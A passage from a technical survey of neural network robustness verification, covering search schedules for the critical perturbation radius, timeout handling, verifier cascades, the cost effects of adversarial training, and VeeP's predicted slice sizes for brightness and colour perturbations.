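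Zhang and colleagues chose the radii to avoid easy queries. For each image they started halfway between 0 and 16/255. If the query ended at a single node, they increased the radius after a proof and decreased it after a violation, until the tree had more than one node. The node counts therefore describe the hard range of radii but don't measure how wide that range is.

In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several hundred queries on three MNIST networks as a baseline for testing whether a solver can reuse earlier runs. They wrote each query as a mixed-integer linear program, in which variables restricted to 0 or 1 encode the neurons' states, and gave the open-source solver SYMPHONY up to one hour to solve it.

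| Network | Robust | Violated | Timeout | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 104 | 10 | 144 | 2 | 260 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | 118 | 26 | 138 | 1 | 283 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 63 | 0 | 192 | 0 | 255 |

Between 49% and 75% of the queries on each network timed out. The 2026 study reports that timeouts were especially common where the answer changes from robust to violated. The researchers first tried 20 radii between 0.001 and 0.4, then added more around the transition in steps of 0.002 until a query timed out, so these shares are not averages over all radii.

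Many of the timeouts also occur at radii well above ε*. An earlier study of robustness distributions by Bosman and colleagues included networks with the same three names, and their average certified radii were between 0.034 and 0.072. At least 16 of the 20 initial radii are larger than these averages, so most of the initial queries should have ended in a violation, but SYMPHONY found only 36 violations in total. SYMPHONY is a general-purpose solver and lacks the attack step that specialised verifiers use to look for counterexamples. Bosman, Liu and colleagues chose it deliberately to study reuse in isolation, and do not present their baseline as state of the art. With such a solver, queries take longer as the radius approaches ε* and remain slow above it.

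The 2025 robustness-distributions study gives better evidence of a peak. Bosman and colleagues searched for the critical radius of 2,301 combinations of an image and one of 12 MNIST networks, using a branch-and-bound verifier with a one-hour limit per query. Queries took 17 minutes on average, with averages for individual networks ranging from about 2 to 26 minutes. In 61 searches (2.6%), the verifier proved robustness at one radius and found a counterexample at a larger one, but failed at one or more radii in between. The researchers call this a critical termination. Some of these failures were due to memory or other errors rather than the time limit, but in each such search, the queries that failed were harder than those on either side.

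Critical terminations were common on more demanding networks. With α,β-CROWN as the verifier, they occurred for 25% of the test images on a traffic-sign network with about 1,000 neurons and for 63% on one with about 6,000. On two conventionally trained convolutional MNIST networks, they occurred for 76% and 78% of the images. The brackets on these two networks were 0.012 and 0.016 wide on average, and the radii on the search grid were 0.002 apart, so the verifier typically left six to eight grid steps around ε* undecided. On the conventionally trained CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier returned no answer at any radius tried for between 19% and 30% of the test images, so the search could not locate ε* for them.

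### Cheap verifiers and complete ones

The running time of an incomplete verifier hardly depends on the radius. Interval bounds take the same number of operations whether ε is 0.001 or 0.4. The triangle relaxation gains some constraints as more neurons become unstable, but it still solves a fixed number of linear programs. When the radius is too large for these methods to prove robustness, they quickly return "unknown".

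On the network with ten pairs, the triangle relaxation verifies radii up to two thirds of ε* using a single node. A complete verifier can cover the remaining third, but this takes almost all of the total computation. That extra computation is needed to find ε* itself, but not to show that the network tolerates a radius of 0.3.

Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, apply several verifiers to each input, from least to most computationally demanding, and stop at the first proof. One proof from a sound verifier is enough, so the cascade certifies every input that any of its verifiers would certify. The first verifier runs on every input, and each later one runs only on the inputs that all earlier ones failed to certify.

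The first stage of the cascade uses linear programming. The second uses semidefinite programming, which describes the neurons with quadratic constraints and usually gives tighter bounds but takes much more computation. In one experiment on MNIST, the semidefinite verifier alone certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes, while the cascade certified 36% in 72 minutes. At most 48% of the inputs could be robust.

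These gains are larger than the design alone explains. The linear-programming stage certified 14% of the inputs, and 14% plus 22% is 36%, so the two verifiers certified almost entirely different inputs, even though the second is supposed to be tighter. Maleki and Adibi report that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge. If every input took equally long, skipping the second stage for 14% of them would save about 22 minutes, but the cascade saved 84, so the skipped inputs must have been unusually slow for the semidefinite solver. The cascade would probably help less if the second stage were more reliable.

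Maleki and Adibi also split a single verifier into stages by adding its constraints in blocks. For one image of an 8, a loose version of the semidefinite relaxation ruled out every other digit except 2, where its lower bound on the margin was −0.036. The full set of constraints raised this bound to 0.179 and completed the proof. Suppose three stages take 1, 2 and 4 units of time, and each of the first two certifies 40% of all inputs. The average time per input is then 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 3 units, a quarter less than running the last stage on every input. In their experiments, staging saved up to 32% of the time without certifying fewer inputs. Skipping stages that barely improved the bound saved up to 53%, with a negligible loss. They report that the cascade as a whole saved up to about 90% on small networks with two layers and 500 hidden neurons.

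Both of their verifiers are incomplete, so an input that no stage proves robust remains unknown, although their algorithm labels it non-robust. An incremental search would need a complete verifier as its last stage to close the bracket.

Whether a fast first stage saves time depends on the radius. If the first stage takes time T₁ and the second takes T₂, the first must settle more than a fraction T₁/T₂ of the queries to save time. It settles nearly all of them well below ε* but almost none close to ε*, where it only adds to the running time. Interval bounds and the full triangle relaxation never succeed at a larger radius after failing at a smaller one, so an upward search can drop a stage that uses either method after its first failure. Above ε* no proof exists, and the useful fast stage is an attack. For this reason, NeuralSAT, one of the tools in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues,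 starts with a random attack.

### What adversarial training does to the cost

Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. The 2025 study by Bosman and colleagues compared conventional training with adversarial training using FGSM, which perturbs each input in one step along the gradient, and PGD, which takes many smaller steps. On a small MNIST network called nn, the average certified radius on test images rose from 0.031 with conventional training to 0.174 with FGSM and 0.268 with PGD. Over all the searches on this network, timeouts rose from 3 to 209 with FGSM and 178 with PGD, and the average query time rose from 5 minutes to 23 and 20 minutes, respectively.

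One likely reason is that a more robust network has its transition at a larger radius, where more neurons are unstable and the triangles are bigger. On a larger network, however, the average time per query stayed at about 25 minutes even though PGD raised the average certified radius from 0.073 to 0.290 and the number of timeouts from 40 to 227.

The training method can also lower the cost. DiffAI computes bounds on the network's outputs over a whole region during training and includes them in the quantity that training minimises. Bosman and colleagues compared it with conventional training and a variant of PGD on the same convolutional MNIST network:

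| Training | Average certified radius (test images) | Timeouts | GPU hours per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.138 | 484 | 2.7 |
| DiffAI | 0.149 | 156 | 0.8 |
| PGD variant | 0.159 | 1,884 | 10.1 |

The certified radii are similar, but the PGD network took 12 times as long per image as the DiffAI network. The PGD network's true critical radii may be somewhat larger than the table suggests, since its brackets were 0.037 wide on average, against 0.006 for DiffAI. Even so, the radius alone is unlikely to explain a difference of this size. DiffAI trains on bounds, which favours networks with tight bounds and leaves the verifier less slack to remove by splitting. PGD trains only on individual inputs and does not favour tight bounds in this way.

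This also affects fast, incomplete verifiers. Maleki and Adibi note that complete verifiers often confirm strong robustness in PGD-trained networks, while common incomplete ones fail to certify some of the same inputs. They also found that a network trained with one relaxation can appear less robust when a verifier uses another. In an incremental search, an incomplete verifier may therefore stop certifying far below ε* on a very robust network, leaving the complete verifier a wide range of radii that requires a lot of computation to search.

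## Choosing the next radius when each query covers the whole ball

When each query covers the whole ball, the only choice left is the radius. A proof at radius 0.05 also covers every smaller radius, so a search can skip most radii and test only a few. A schedule is a rule that picks the next radius based on the answers so far. Schedules differ in how many queries they need, how many of those queries are above ε*, and how they handle timeouts.

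The example throughout this section has a critical radius of 0.053, a search range of 0 to 0.4, and a target precision δ of 0.001. Every query gets a definite answer until timeouts are introduced.

### Fixed steps, doubling and bisection

The simplest schedule raises the radius by a fixed step h until a query fails:

```
r ← 0
while verify(r + h) = robust:  r ← r + h
return [r, r + h]
```

With a step size of h = 0.001, the verifier proves robustness at 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.053, then finds a counterexample at 0.054. That takes 54 queries, and it would take 400 if ε* were just below 0.4. But the schedule doesn't need an upper limit set in advance, and only its last query lies above ε*.

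Doubling reaches the right order of magnitude much sooner:

```
r ← r₀
while verify(r) = robust:  r ← 2r
return [r/2, r]
```

Doubling from r₀ = 0.001, the search proves robustness at six radii, the largest being 0.032, and the seventh query finds a counterexample at 0.064. If the first query fails, the bracket is [0, r₀]. Once one proof has succeeded, the doubling schedule never tests a radius above 2ε*, which helps a user who has no idea how large ε* is. But the bracket it then returns, here [0.032, 0.064], is as wide as its lower end, so another schedule has to narrow it.

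Bisection starts from a bracket [a, b] and always tests the middle:

```
while b − a > δ:
    r ← (a + b) / 2
    if verify(r) = robust:  a ← r
    else:                   b ← r
```

Each answer halves the bracket, so bisection takes log₂((b − a)/δ) queries, rounded up. For [0, 0.4] and δ = 0.001, the ratio is 400, between 2⁸ and 2⁹, so bisection takes 9 queries wherever ε* is. In the example, it tests 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.075, 0.0625, 0.05625, 0.053125, 0.0515625 and 0.05234375, and ends with a bracket about 0.0008 wide. Halving δ adds one query to bisection but doubles the number of fixed steps.

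Doubling first and then bisecting [0.032, 0.064] takes 7 + 5 = 12 queries. That is three more than bisection alone, but the search would also have worked if ε* had been above 0.4.

*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses bisection to find the exact threshold for quantized networks, which compute with small integers instead of real numbers. The radius is also an integer, so the search ends when the network is robust at r but not at r + 1. With 8-bit inputs, r has 256 possible values, so 8 queries are enough. The search has to run on the quantized network itself, because rounding the weights can make a robust network non-robust or a non-robust one robust.

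### Taking the upper end from an attack

Bisection assumes that b is a violated radius. Bosman and colleagues chose 0.4 as their largest radius so that every image would have some perturbation that fools the network, and Elsaleh and colleagues assume that both ends of the initial bracket are valid. If the network is robust at 0.4, all nine answers in the example are "robust", and the search ends with the bracket [0.3992, 0.4] without having found a counterexample to support the upper end.

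If an adversarial attack such as PGD finds a counterexample, the counterexample's distance from x₀ is an upper bound on ε* and can replace an assumed upper end of the bracket. The attack does not rule out a closer counterexample, so it cannot supply the lower end.

The saving in queries is modest. If an attack finds a counterexample at distance 0.07, bisecting [0, 0.07] takes 7 queries instead of 9, because each halving of the initial bracket saves only one query. The saved queries are those far above ε*. A verifier with a good attack of its own answers these in seconds anyway, but a general-purpose solver such as SYMPHONY may use its whole time limit on each one.

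Searching the line from x₀ to the counterexample can tighten the bound, and checking each point takes a single run of the network. Suppose an attack on the two-neuron network returns (0.6, 0.9), where the margin is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Scaling this input by t gives a margin of 1 − 1.5t, which is negative for every t above 2/3. The distance therefore falls from 0.9 to just over 0.6 without any query. The search can't reach the true value of 0.5 because this line points in the wrong direction.

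The verifier's counterexamples can also lie closer to the original input than the queried radius, so Elsaleh and colleagues use their distance from that input as the new upper end of the search range. How much this helps depends on how the verifier finds counterexamples. A linear-programming solver usually returns a corner of the region it searches, and for an image of 784 pixels a corner needs at least 784 tight constraints. If the current case fixes the states of fewer than 784 neurons, some of those constraints must be limits on individual pixels. The counterexample then normally has a pixel at the edge of the ball, so its distance equals the queried radius. An attack that aims for the nearest violation, such as DeepFool, is more likely to return a closer counterexample.

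### Schedules for incomplete verifiers

The same schedules work with an incomplete verifier, but its failures put no upper bound on ε*, so the search is for the largest radius that this verifier can certify instead of ε*.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a typical example. Their verifier, MaxLin, computes linear bounds for image classifiers with MaxPool layers, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values. The search starts at r = 0.005 with a = 0 and b = 1, and runs for 15 rounds:

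- If MaxLin certifies r, then a becomes r, and the next radius is the smaller of 2r and (a + b)/2.
- If it does not, then b becomes r, and the next radius is the larger of r/2 and (a + b)/2.

The rule doubles the radius until it gets near a known failure and bisects from then on. After a success, 2r is the smaller option exactly when r is less than a third of b. After a failure, b equals r and a is at least 0, so the midpoint is never below r/2 and the rule always picks it, which makes the halving option redundant.

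If MaxLin could certify every radius up to 0.053, the search would succeed at 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, fail at 0.08, and spend the other ten rounds bisecting [0.04, 0.08]. The final interval would be about 0.00004 wide. Xiao and colleagues put the width after 15 rounds at 2⁻¹⁵ or less, roughly 0.00003. Fifteen halvings of [0, 1] would achieve that, but the doubling rounds don't halve the interval. For a certified radius between 0.32 and 0.64, only seven rounds remain for bisection, so the final width is 0.0025. In their results, average radii that large appear only when perturbations are measured by the sum of absolute changes, and the error in those cases is below 1%.

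The printed algorithm has a small flaw that matters in principle. It returns the radius it would have tested next, which MaxLin has not certified. Returning a, the lower end of the final bracket, would give a certified radius and lower the result by at most half the bracket's width.

A fixed number of rounds suits this kind of verifier because each round takes about the same time at any radius. On the largest network, with 703,512 neurons, a search averaged about three hours per image, or roughly 12 minutes per round. Running the same search with different verifiers also shows which one has tighter bounds. On a five-layer MNIST network, the older verifier CNN-Cert certified an average radius of 0.0129 in the max norm, and MaxLin certified 0.0271 in about the same time. Each average covers only ten images.

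Because MaxLin treats ReLU neurons with DeepPoly's slope rule, the search can settle on a radius well below the largest one MaxLin could certify.

Researchers still use binary search on newer architectures. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses it to find the largest certified radius for transformers that classify sentences as positive or negative. The perturbation changes one word's vector, and the radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to that vector's entries. Across ten models and 1,400 verification tasks, the paper's bounds usually certified larger radii than the previous best method, up to 3.6 times as large on six-layer models.

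The stronger of the two methods tunes the slopes of its bounds separately for each query and stops as soon as the lower bound on the margin becomes positive. When a query fails, the bound never becomes positive, so tuning continues until it reaches some limit. Failures therefore take longer than successes, even though this verifier does no branching.

### Testing several radii at once

All the schedules so far wait for one answer before choosing the next radius. Bosman and colleagues instead use k-binary search, an adaptation of a 2004 method for searches in which answers arrive late or not at all:

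```
1. choose k radii that divide the bracket into k + 1 equal parts; start a query at each
2. when a query answers robust at r:    a ← r; cancel running queries below r
   when a query answers violated at r:  b ← r; cancel running queries above r
3. give each free processor a new radius inside the bracket
4. stop when no untested radius remains between a and b
```

If all k queries in a round finish together, the round shrinks the bracket by a factor of k + 1. Shrinking it from 0.4 to 0.001 then takes 9 rounds with k = 1 (plain bisection), 6 with k = 2 and 3 with k = 8. The total number of queries rises from 9 with k = 1 to as many as 12 with k = 2 and 24 with k = 8. Eight processors therefore make the search at most three times faster in this example.

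Bosman and colleagues measured the effect on 1,147 pairings of a training image with one of 12 MNIST networks. They searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 and gave each query its own processor core.

| Queries in parallel (k) | Average queries per search | Most queries in one search | Average processor time (s) | Average waiting time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 74 | 10,162 | 9,781 |
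| 2 | 11.78 | 19 | 12,750 | 6,717 |
| 4 | 18.33 | 31 | 19,582 | 5,574 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 54 | 27,234 | 4,433 |
| 16 | 22.46 | 54 | 15,657 | 5,878 |

Every k led to the same certified radii, so the best choice depends on which resource is scarce. Setting k = 2 requires the fewest queries, k = 1 uses the least processor time, and k = 8 gives the shortest wait. With k = 8, the user waits less than half as long as with plain bisection, but the processors do 2.7 times the work. The wait gets longer again at k = 16. Bosman and colleagues point out that running more queries in parallel leaves less memory for each one.

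Cancelling redundant queries often saves little time. When two radii both lie below ε*, a proof at the larger one makes the query at the smaller one redundant, but the larger radius is nearer to ε* and its query usually takes longer, so the smaller one has often finished already. Above ε*, a counterexample at the smaller radius makes the query at the larger one redundant, but the smaller radius is now the one nearer to ε*, and its query tends to be slower. Cancelling helps most when running times are irregular.

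The averages for k = 1, 2 and 4 are also higher than the theoretical maxima of 8, 11 and 17 queries. These maxima were derived for searches with at most one missing answer, but the searches had 1.68 on average, counting timeouts and queries that ran out of memory. One search with k = 1 needed 74 queries.

### When a query times out

A timeout leaves the bracket unchanged, so plain bisection would test the same midpoint again and get stuck. Elsaleh and colleagues published a rule for this case in March 2026. In the notation used here, their algorithm is:

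```
 1  a ← lower end;  b ← upper end;  ratio ← 1/2;  direction ← down
 2  while b − a > δ and time remains:
 3      w ← b − a
 4      if direction = down:  r ← b − ratio · w
 5      if direction = up:    r ← a + ratio · w
 6      answer ← verify(r)
 7      robust:    a ← r;  ratio ← 1/2;  direction ← down
 8      violated:  b ← distance of the counterexample;  ratio ← 1/2;  direction ← down
 9      timeout while direction = down:  ratio ← ratio/2;  direction ← up
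10      timeout while direction = up:    direction ← down
11  return a, b
```

Line 1 sets the initial bracket, and line 2 stops the loop when the bracket is narrow enough or the time budget runs out. Lines 3 to 5 choose the radius, measuring from the upper end of the bracket for "down" and from the lower end for "up". With a ratio of 1/2, both give the midpoint, so the algorithm is ordinary bisection as long as every query gets an answer.

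Lines 7 and 8 move one end of the bracket and return to bisection. (The full version also passes on conflict clauses from earlier queries at larger radii.) After a timeout at the midpoint, line 9 reduces the ratio to 1/4 and switches direction, so the next radius is a quarter of the way up the bracket. If that query times out too, line 10 switches direction but keeps the ratio, so the next radius is three quarters of the way up. Further timeouts lead to 1/8, 7/8, 1/16, 15/16 and so on. The search moves from the middle towards both ends, where the queries should be easier, and at each distance it tries for a proof before a counterexample.

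In the example, suppose now that every query at a radius within 0.002 of ε* = 0.053 times out and each counterexample lies exactly at the queried radius.

| Query | Radius | Answer | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | violated | [0, 0.2] |
| 2 | 0.1 | violated | [0, 0.1] |
| 3 | 0.05 | robust | [0.05, 0.1] |
| 4 | 0.075 | violated | [0.05, 0.075] |
| 5 | 0.0625 | violated | [0.05, 0.0625] |
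| 6 | 0.05625 | violated | [0.05, 0.05625] |
| 7 | 0.053125 | timeout | unchanged |
| 8 | 0.0515625 | timeout | unchanged |
| 9 | 0.0546875 | timeout | unchanged |
| 10 | 0.05078125 | robust | [0.05078, 0.05625] |

Six conclusive queries reduce the bracket from 0.4 to 0.00625. The next four, three of them timeouts, remove only another 0.0008.

After query 10 the algorithm returns to the midpoint, now 0.0535, which times out again. The search times out four times before finding a counterexample at 0.05557, and six more times before finding one at 0.05527. By then 13 queries have used their full time limit, and the bracket is still 0.0045 wide. The bracket cannot become narrower than 0.004, because every radius between 0.051 and 0.055 times out. The search therefore continues until the time budget runs out, without reaching δ = 0.001.

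Part of this waste is avoidable. The algorithm doesn't record which radii timed out, so it keeps returning to the middle of the difficult range. After query 10, the timeouts so far span 0.0516 to 0.0547. A search that recorded them could next test about 0.0555, halfway between 0.0547 and the upper end, and would get a counterexample immediately instead of after four timeouts. Retrying the middle occasionally still makes some sense, because a verifier can succeed at one radius after failing at a slightly different one.

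Elsaleh and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,000 MNIST images with a small fully connected network and δ = 0.001. Only 160 searches reached that precision in time, or 185 with conflict reuse. The cause could be that queries timed out over a range of radii wider than δ, or that the searches were slow.

### The fewest queries are not always the cheapest

Counting queries weights them equally, but a failed query can take far longer than a proof. The table compares four schedules for ε* = 0.053, assuming that each proof takes one minute and each failed query takes F minutes, and ignoring the timeouts near ε* for now. The third schedule raises the radius by 0.008 until a query fails at 0.056, then goes back to 0.048 and continues in steps of 0.001.

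| Schedule | Proofs | Failures | Minutes if F = 1 | Minutes if F = 20 | Minutes if F = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection of [0, 0.4] | 3 | 6 | 9 | 123 | 363 |
| Doubling, then bisection | 9 | 3 | 12 | 69 | 189 |
| Steps of 0.008, then 0.001 | 11 | 2 | 13 | 51 | 131 |
| Steps of 0.001 | 53 | 1 | 54 | 73 | 113 |

Bisection needs the fewest queries, but six of its nine queries fail because ε* is near the bottom of the range. Once a failure takes more than ten times as long as a proof, 54 small steps are faster than bisection. The table makes small steps look somewhat faster than they are, because it assumes that every proof takes the same time. Proofs take longer near ε*, and the last five of the 53 small steps that succeed are within 0.004 of it.

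A search can also allow for unequal times by testing below the midpoint. Suppose it always tests a fraction p of the way up the bracket. A proof leaves a fraction 1 − p of the bracket and takes one minute, while a failure leaves only p but takes F minutes. Both outcomes make the same progress per minute if

ln(1/(1 − p)) = ln(1/p) / F.

For F = 20 this gives p ≈ 0.11, so the search should test a radius about a ninth of the way up the bracket. Narrowing the bracket from 0.4 to 0.001 then takes between 53 and 74 minutes, wherever ε* lies. Under the same assumptions, bisection takes from 9 minutes, if every query succeeds, to 180 minutes, if every query fails.

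Whether to test low or high depends on the verifier. Testing low suits SYMPHONY, which stays slow far above ε*, and the slope-tuning method of Liu and colleagues, which can stop early only when it succeeds. Testing high suits a verifier that finds counterexamples quickly. On the network with ten pairs of neurons, only the proofs close to ε* are slow, so the search should start above ε* and work down, leaving the proofs until the bracket is narrow.

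## Extending a proven region by slices of predicted size

With slices, the verifier must check every part of the range once, whereas a search over balls can skip most radii. Each query starts where the proven region ends, and the only choice is how large to make the next slice. VeeP, a procedure by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, predicts the best size from the running times and output bounds of its most recent queries.

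### Describing the feature to the verifier

Brightening an image adds the same amount t to every pixel. In the smallest box around the brightened images, pixels can change independently, so the box also contains many images that no brightness change produces. On the two-neuron network, brightening the origin by t gives the input (t, t). The sums entering the neurons are 2t and 0, and the margin is 1 − 2t. In the box, the second sum ranges over [−t, t], and interval bounds guarantee a margin of only 1 − 3t.

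An extra input layer avoids this loss. For brightness, Elboher and colleagues add one neuron that holds the change and connect it to every pixel with weight 1. This layer and the weighted sums after it are linear, so a verifier can combine them. In the example, the verifier then gets exactly 2t and 0, so even interval bounds give the true margin.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen take the idea from an earlier tool, Semantify-NN. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes how that tool puts the parameters of a rotation, translation or colour shift into the network, so that verifiers built for norm balls can handle them. Semantify-NN's layer for hue, saturation and lightness would take more than 60 GB on 224 × 224 images. Most of its weights are zero, so VeeP uses a sparse layer instead.

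Even with such a layer, the bounds loosen as the range of t widens, so a large feature neighbourhood usually has to be split.

### Steps, sequences and total time

A verification step is a pair (s, δ), where s is the point at which the slice starts and δ is its diameter. A verification sequence is a series of steps that ends when either the robust slices cover the whole target range from 0 to D, or they cover the range from 0 to s and a slice of the minimum diameter δ_min starting at s fails. The aim is to find the sequence with the least total time, including failed steps. How long a step takes is unknown until it has run, so the time has to be guessed beforehand.

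Two older methods do not use predictions. Uniform splitting cuts the range into equal slices before the first query. Lazy splitting, a form of branch and bound, submits the whole range and halves any part that fails. Elsaleh and colleagues similarly halve the widest input range after a timeout.

### The slice size that takes the least time

Proof velocity measures how much diameter a query proves per second. If the verifier proves a slice of diameter δ in time t(δ), the velocity is

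V(δ) = δ / t(δ).

If the query fails, the velocity is zero. Suppose for now that all slices of the same diameter take the same time. Covering the range then takes D/δ queries of t(δ) seconds each, or D/V(δ) seconds in total. The diameter with the highest velocity therefore gives the lowest total time.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen measured velocities for three verifiers that use linear approximations. For small networks or narrow slices, the time per query was almost constant. For larger ones it grew roughly exponentially with the diameter, because looser bounds lead the verifier to run more refinement steps. The formula t(δ) = exp(βδ)/α, with β ≥ 0, covers both cases and gives

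V(δ) = α·δ·exp(−βδ).

If β = 0, velocity keeps rising with the diameter, and the best slice is the largest one the verifier can prove. If β is positive, the derivative

V′(δ) = α·(1 − βδ)·exp(−βδ)

is positive below δ = 1/β and negative above it, so the velocity peaks at δ = 1/β. (The VeeP paper calls V convex, which it isn't, but a single peak is all the method needs.) At the peak, a query takes e ≈ 2.7 times as long as a very small one, whatever the values of α and β.

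Suppose a query takes 10·exp(4δ) seconds and the target diameter is 1. Then β = 4, and the best slice diameter is 0.25.

| Slice diameter | Queries | Seconds per query | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 546 | 546 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73.9 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 27.2 | 109 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14.9 | 149 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10.4 | 1,041 |

The optimum is fairly flat. Slices twice the best size add 36% to the total time, and slices half the best size add 21%, so a rough estimate of β is good enough.

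These totals assume that every query succeeds. Suppose the verifier can prove only slices of size 0.3 or less, and failed queries take as long as successful ones. Lazy splitting then fails on the full range and both halves before proving the four quarters. This takes about 802 seconds, of which the quarters take 109.

Uniform splitting wastes time when one part of the range is harder than the rest. If the verifier can prove slices of 0.25 up to s = 0.9 but only slices of 0.02 after that, uniform splitting has to use 0.02 everywhere, which takes 50 queries and 542 seconds. Four slices of 0.225 followed by five of 0.02 cover the same range in 153 seconds.

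### Predicting which slices will pass

VeeP also has to estimate the largest slice that the verifier can prove. For this it uses a quantity called sensitivity, which is a lower bound on the margin over the slice, so a high sensitivity is good. If the verifier's bounds show that the score of the correct class y is at least l_y, and that the score of each other class k is at most u_k, then

S(δ) = l_y − (largest u_k).

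The slice is robust if S(δ) is positive. At δ = 0 the slice is a single image, and S(0) is its ordinary margin, which takes one run of the network to compute.

As the slice widens, S falls faster and faster. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs and nine ReLU neurons. Up to a diameter of 1 every neuron is stable and the sensitivity stays at 2.8. Then one neuron becomes unstable, and the sensitivity falls by 1 per unit of diameter. From a diameter of 2 a further neuron is unstable, and it falls by 2.2 per unit. In a large network, neurons become unstable at such short intervals that the many straight pieces look like a smooth curve, which the researchers approximate by

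S(δ) = a + b·exp(cδ).

For a curve that falls and steepens, b is negative and c is positive. It crosses zero at δ_max = ln(−a/b)/c.

VeeP picks the diameter with the highest predicted velocity among those with positive predicted sensitivity. This diameter is 1/β if 1/β is below δ_max, and otherwise a value just below δ_max.

### Fitting the curves to earlier queries

The constants in both formulas are unknown and change along the range. Running several test queries at every new starting point would take too long, so VeeP reuses its latest queries, on the assumption that neighbouring slices behave alike. It fits the sensitivity curve to M examples and the velocity curve to M − 1, with M = 3 in the experiments.

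With M = 3, the last two queries provide the velocity examples. Two points determine two constants, so the least-squares fit simply passes through both, and

β = ln(t₂/t₁) / (δ₂ − δ₁).

In the example above, a slice of 0.05 takes 12.2 seconds and a slice of 0.10 takes 14.9 seconds. These times give β = 4 and a best diameter of 0.25, which VeeP has not yet tried.

VeeP fits the sensitivity curve's three constants to the margin of the image at the start of the new slice and the results of the last two queries. Those queries started from images with other margins, so VeeP shifts each old result by the difference between the new starting margin and the old one. In effect, it assumes that a slice of a given diameter lowers the bound by the same amount wherever it starts.

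Suppose that slices of 0.05 and 0.10 lowered the bound by 0.175 and 0.411. The fitted drop is then about 0.5·(exp(6δ) − 1), and the choice depends on the margin that is left:

| Margin at the start of the slice | Largest slice predicted to pass | Velocity peak | Slice chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.268 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.183 | 0.25 | just under 0.183 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.25 | just under 0.030 |

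Far from the critical diameter, running time limits the slices. Close to it, the shrinking margin does.

VeeP has no earlier queries to base predictions on at first, so it begins with M − 1 slices of small preset diameters. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen show a run on AlexNetTiny, a network with 444,000 neurons, where the perturbation brightens an ImageNet photograph by up to 0.2. The preset slices, with diameters of 0.0001 and 0.001, both passed. The margin was then 1.52, and the fitted curves gave a diameter of 0.0028 for the third slice.

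Slices this small provide little information about β. If query times followed 10·exp(4δ), the times for the two preset slices would differ by only 0.4%, which a computer's ordinary timing variation can hide. VeeP can estimate β properly only once its slices have grown.

### After a failed query

If a query fails, VeeP tries a smaller slice from the same starting point. It can still use the failed query, because an incomplete verifier returns bounds on the scores even when they are too loose for a proof. These bounds give a sensitivity at or below zero for the failed diameter. The next sensitivity curve passes through this point and the positive margin at δ = 0. If the sensitivities of its three examples fall steadily, the curve crosses zero between these two points, so the next slice is smaller than the failed one. VeeP also includes the failed query in the velocity fit with a velocity of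 zero, which shifts the estimated peak towards smaller diameters.

VeeP then corrects the prediction in case the fit is poor. If the predicted diameter exceeds one that failed within the last M steps, VeeP replaces it with the smaller of the most recently verified and most recently failed diameters. It then subtracts a small constant and uses δ_min (10⁻⁵ in the experiments) if the result is smaller than that.

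These corrections guarantee termination but are slow when the fit is repeatedly wrong. With a constant of 0.005, for instance, reducing a failed slice from 0.20 to 0.10 could take 20 more queries, whereas halving it would take one. VeeP therefore relies on the fit for large reductions.

### Two features at once

With two features, such as brightness and contrast, the neighbourhood is a rectangle. VeeP covers it with squares because predicting a separate diameter for each feature would multiply the prediction work by the number of features. The fit also uses the nearest earlier square, which may be in the row below rather than among the latest queries.

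In an MNIST example from the VeeP paper, both target diameters are 0.08. The first square has a side of 0.018, and further squares extend the row to a brightness change of 0.08. The next row starts at a contrast change of 0.018. The squares in the first row differ in size, so some squares above them have to start lower. One starts at 0.017 because a square beneath it reaches only that far, so the rows overlap slightly but leave no gap.

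The number of slices grows exponentially with the number of features. If each feature needs 20 slices on its own, two features together need about 400 and five need 3.2 million. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen give a worst-case limit of (D/δ_min)ᵀ successful steps for T features. With D = 0.08, the limit is 8,000 for one feature and 64 million for two. Their implementation handles at most two features.

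Measured times grow in the same way. On one MNIST network, VeeP took half a minute on average for brightness alone and 26 minutes for brightness with contrast. On the CIFAR-10 network ResNetTiny, the average rose from 8 minutes on one GPU to 73 minutes on eight.

Equal sides can also be a poor choice if one feature causes most of the looseness. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) argues that the width of an input range poorly predicts how much error it causes. VeeP's squares do not account for this, and neither does the lazy method it was compared with, which always halves the wider range. The problem does not arise with one feature, since there is only one range to split.

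### Experiments

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used GPUPoly, an incomplete verifier that runs on graphics processors and computes linear bounds. The networks had between 50,000 and 600,000 neurons and classified images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The features were brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness.

For each image, the researchers ran a grid search for the smallest feature change that makes the network misclassify it, and used that as the target diameter. This is an upper bound on the critical diameter, so each method covered at least the percentage of the provable range given below. Uniform splitting had some advantage because the researchers did not count the time spent on preliminary runs to choose its slice size.

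Most runs had one graphics processor and a limit of 90 minutes. Those with brightness and contrast together on ResNetTiny had eight processors and three hours. Some of the averages over 50 images were:

| Network and feature | VeeP | Lazy splitting | Uniform splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SuperConv, brightness | 100% in 0.5 min | 100% in 1.2 min | 98% in 4.1 min |
| MNIST, FC-5000x10, brightness and contrast | 94% in 55 min | 59% in 86 min | 62% in 82 min |
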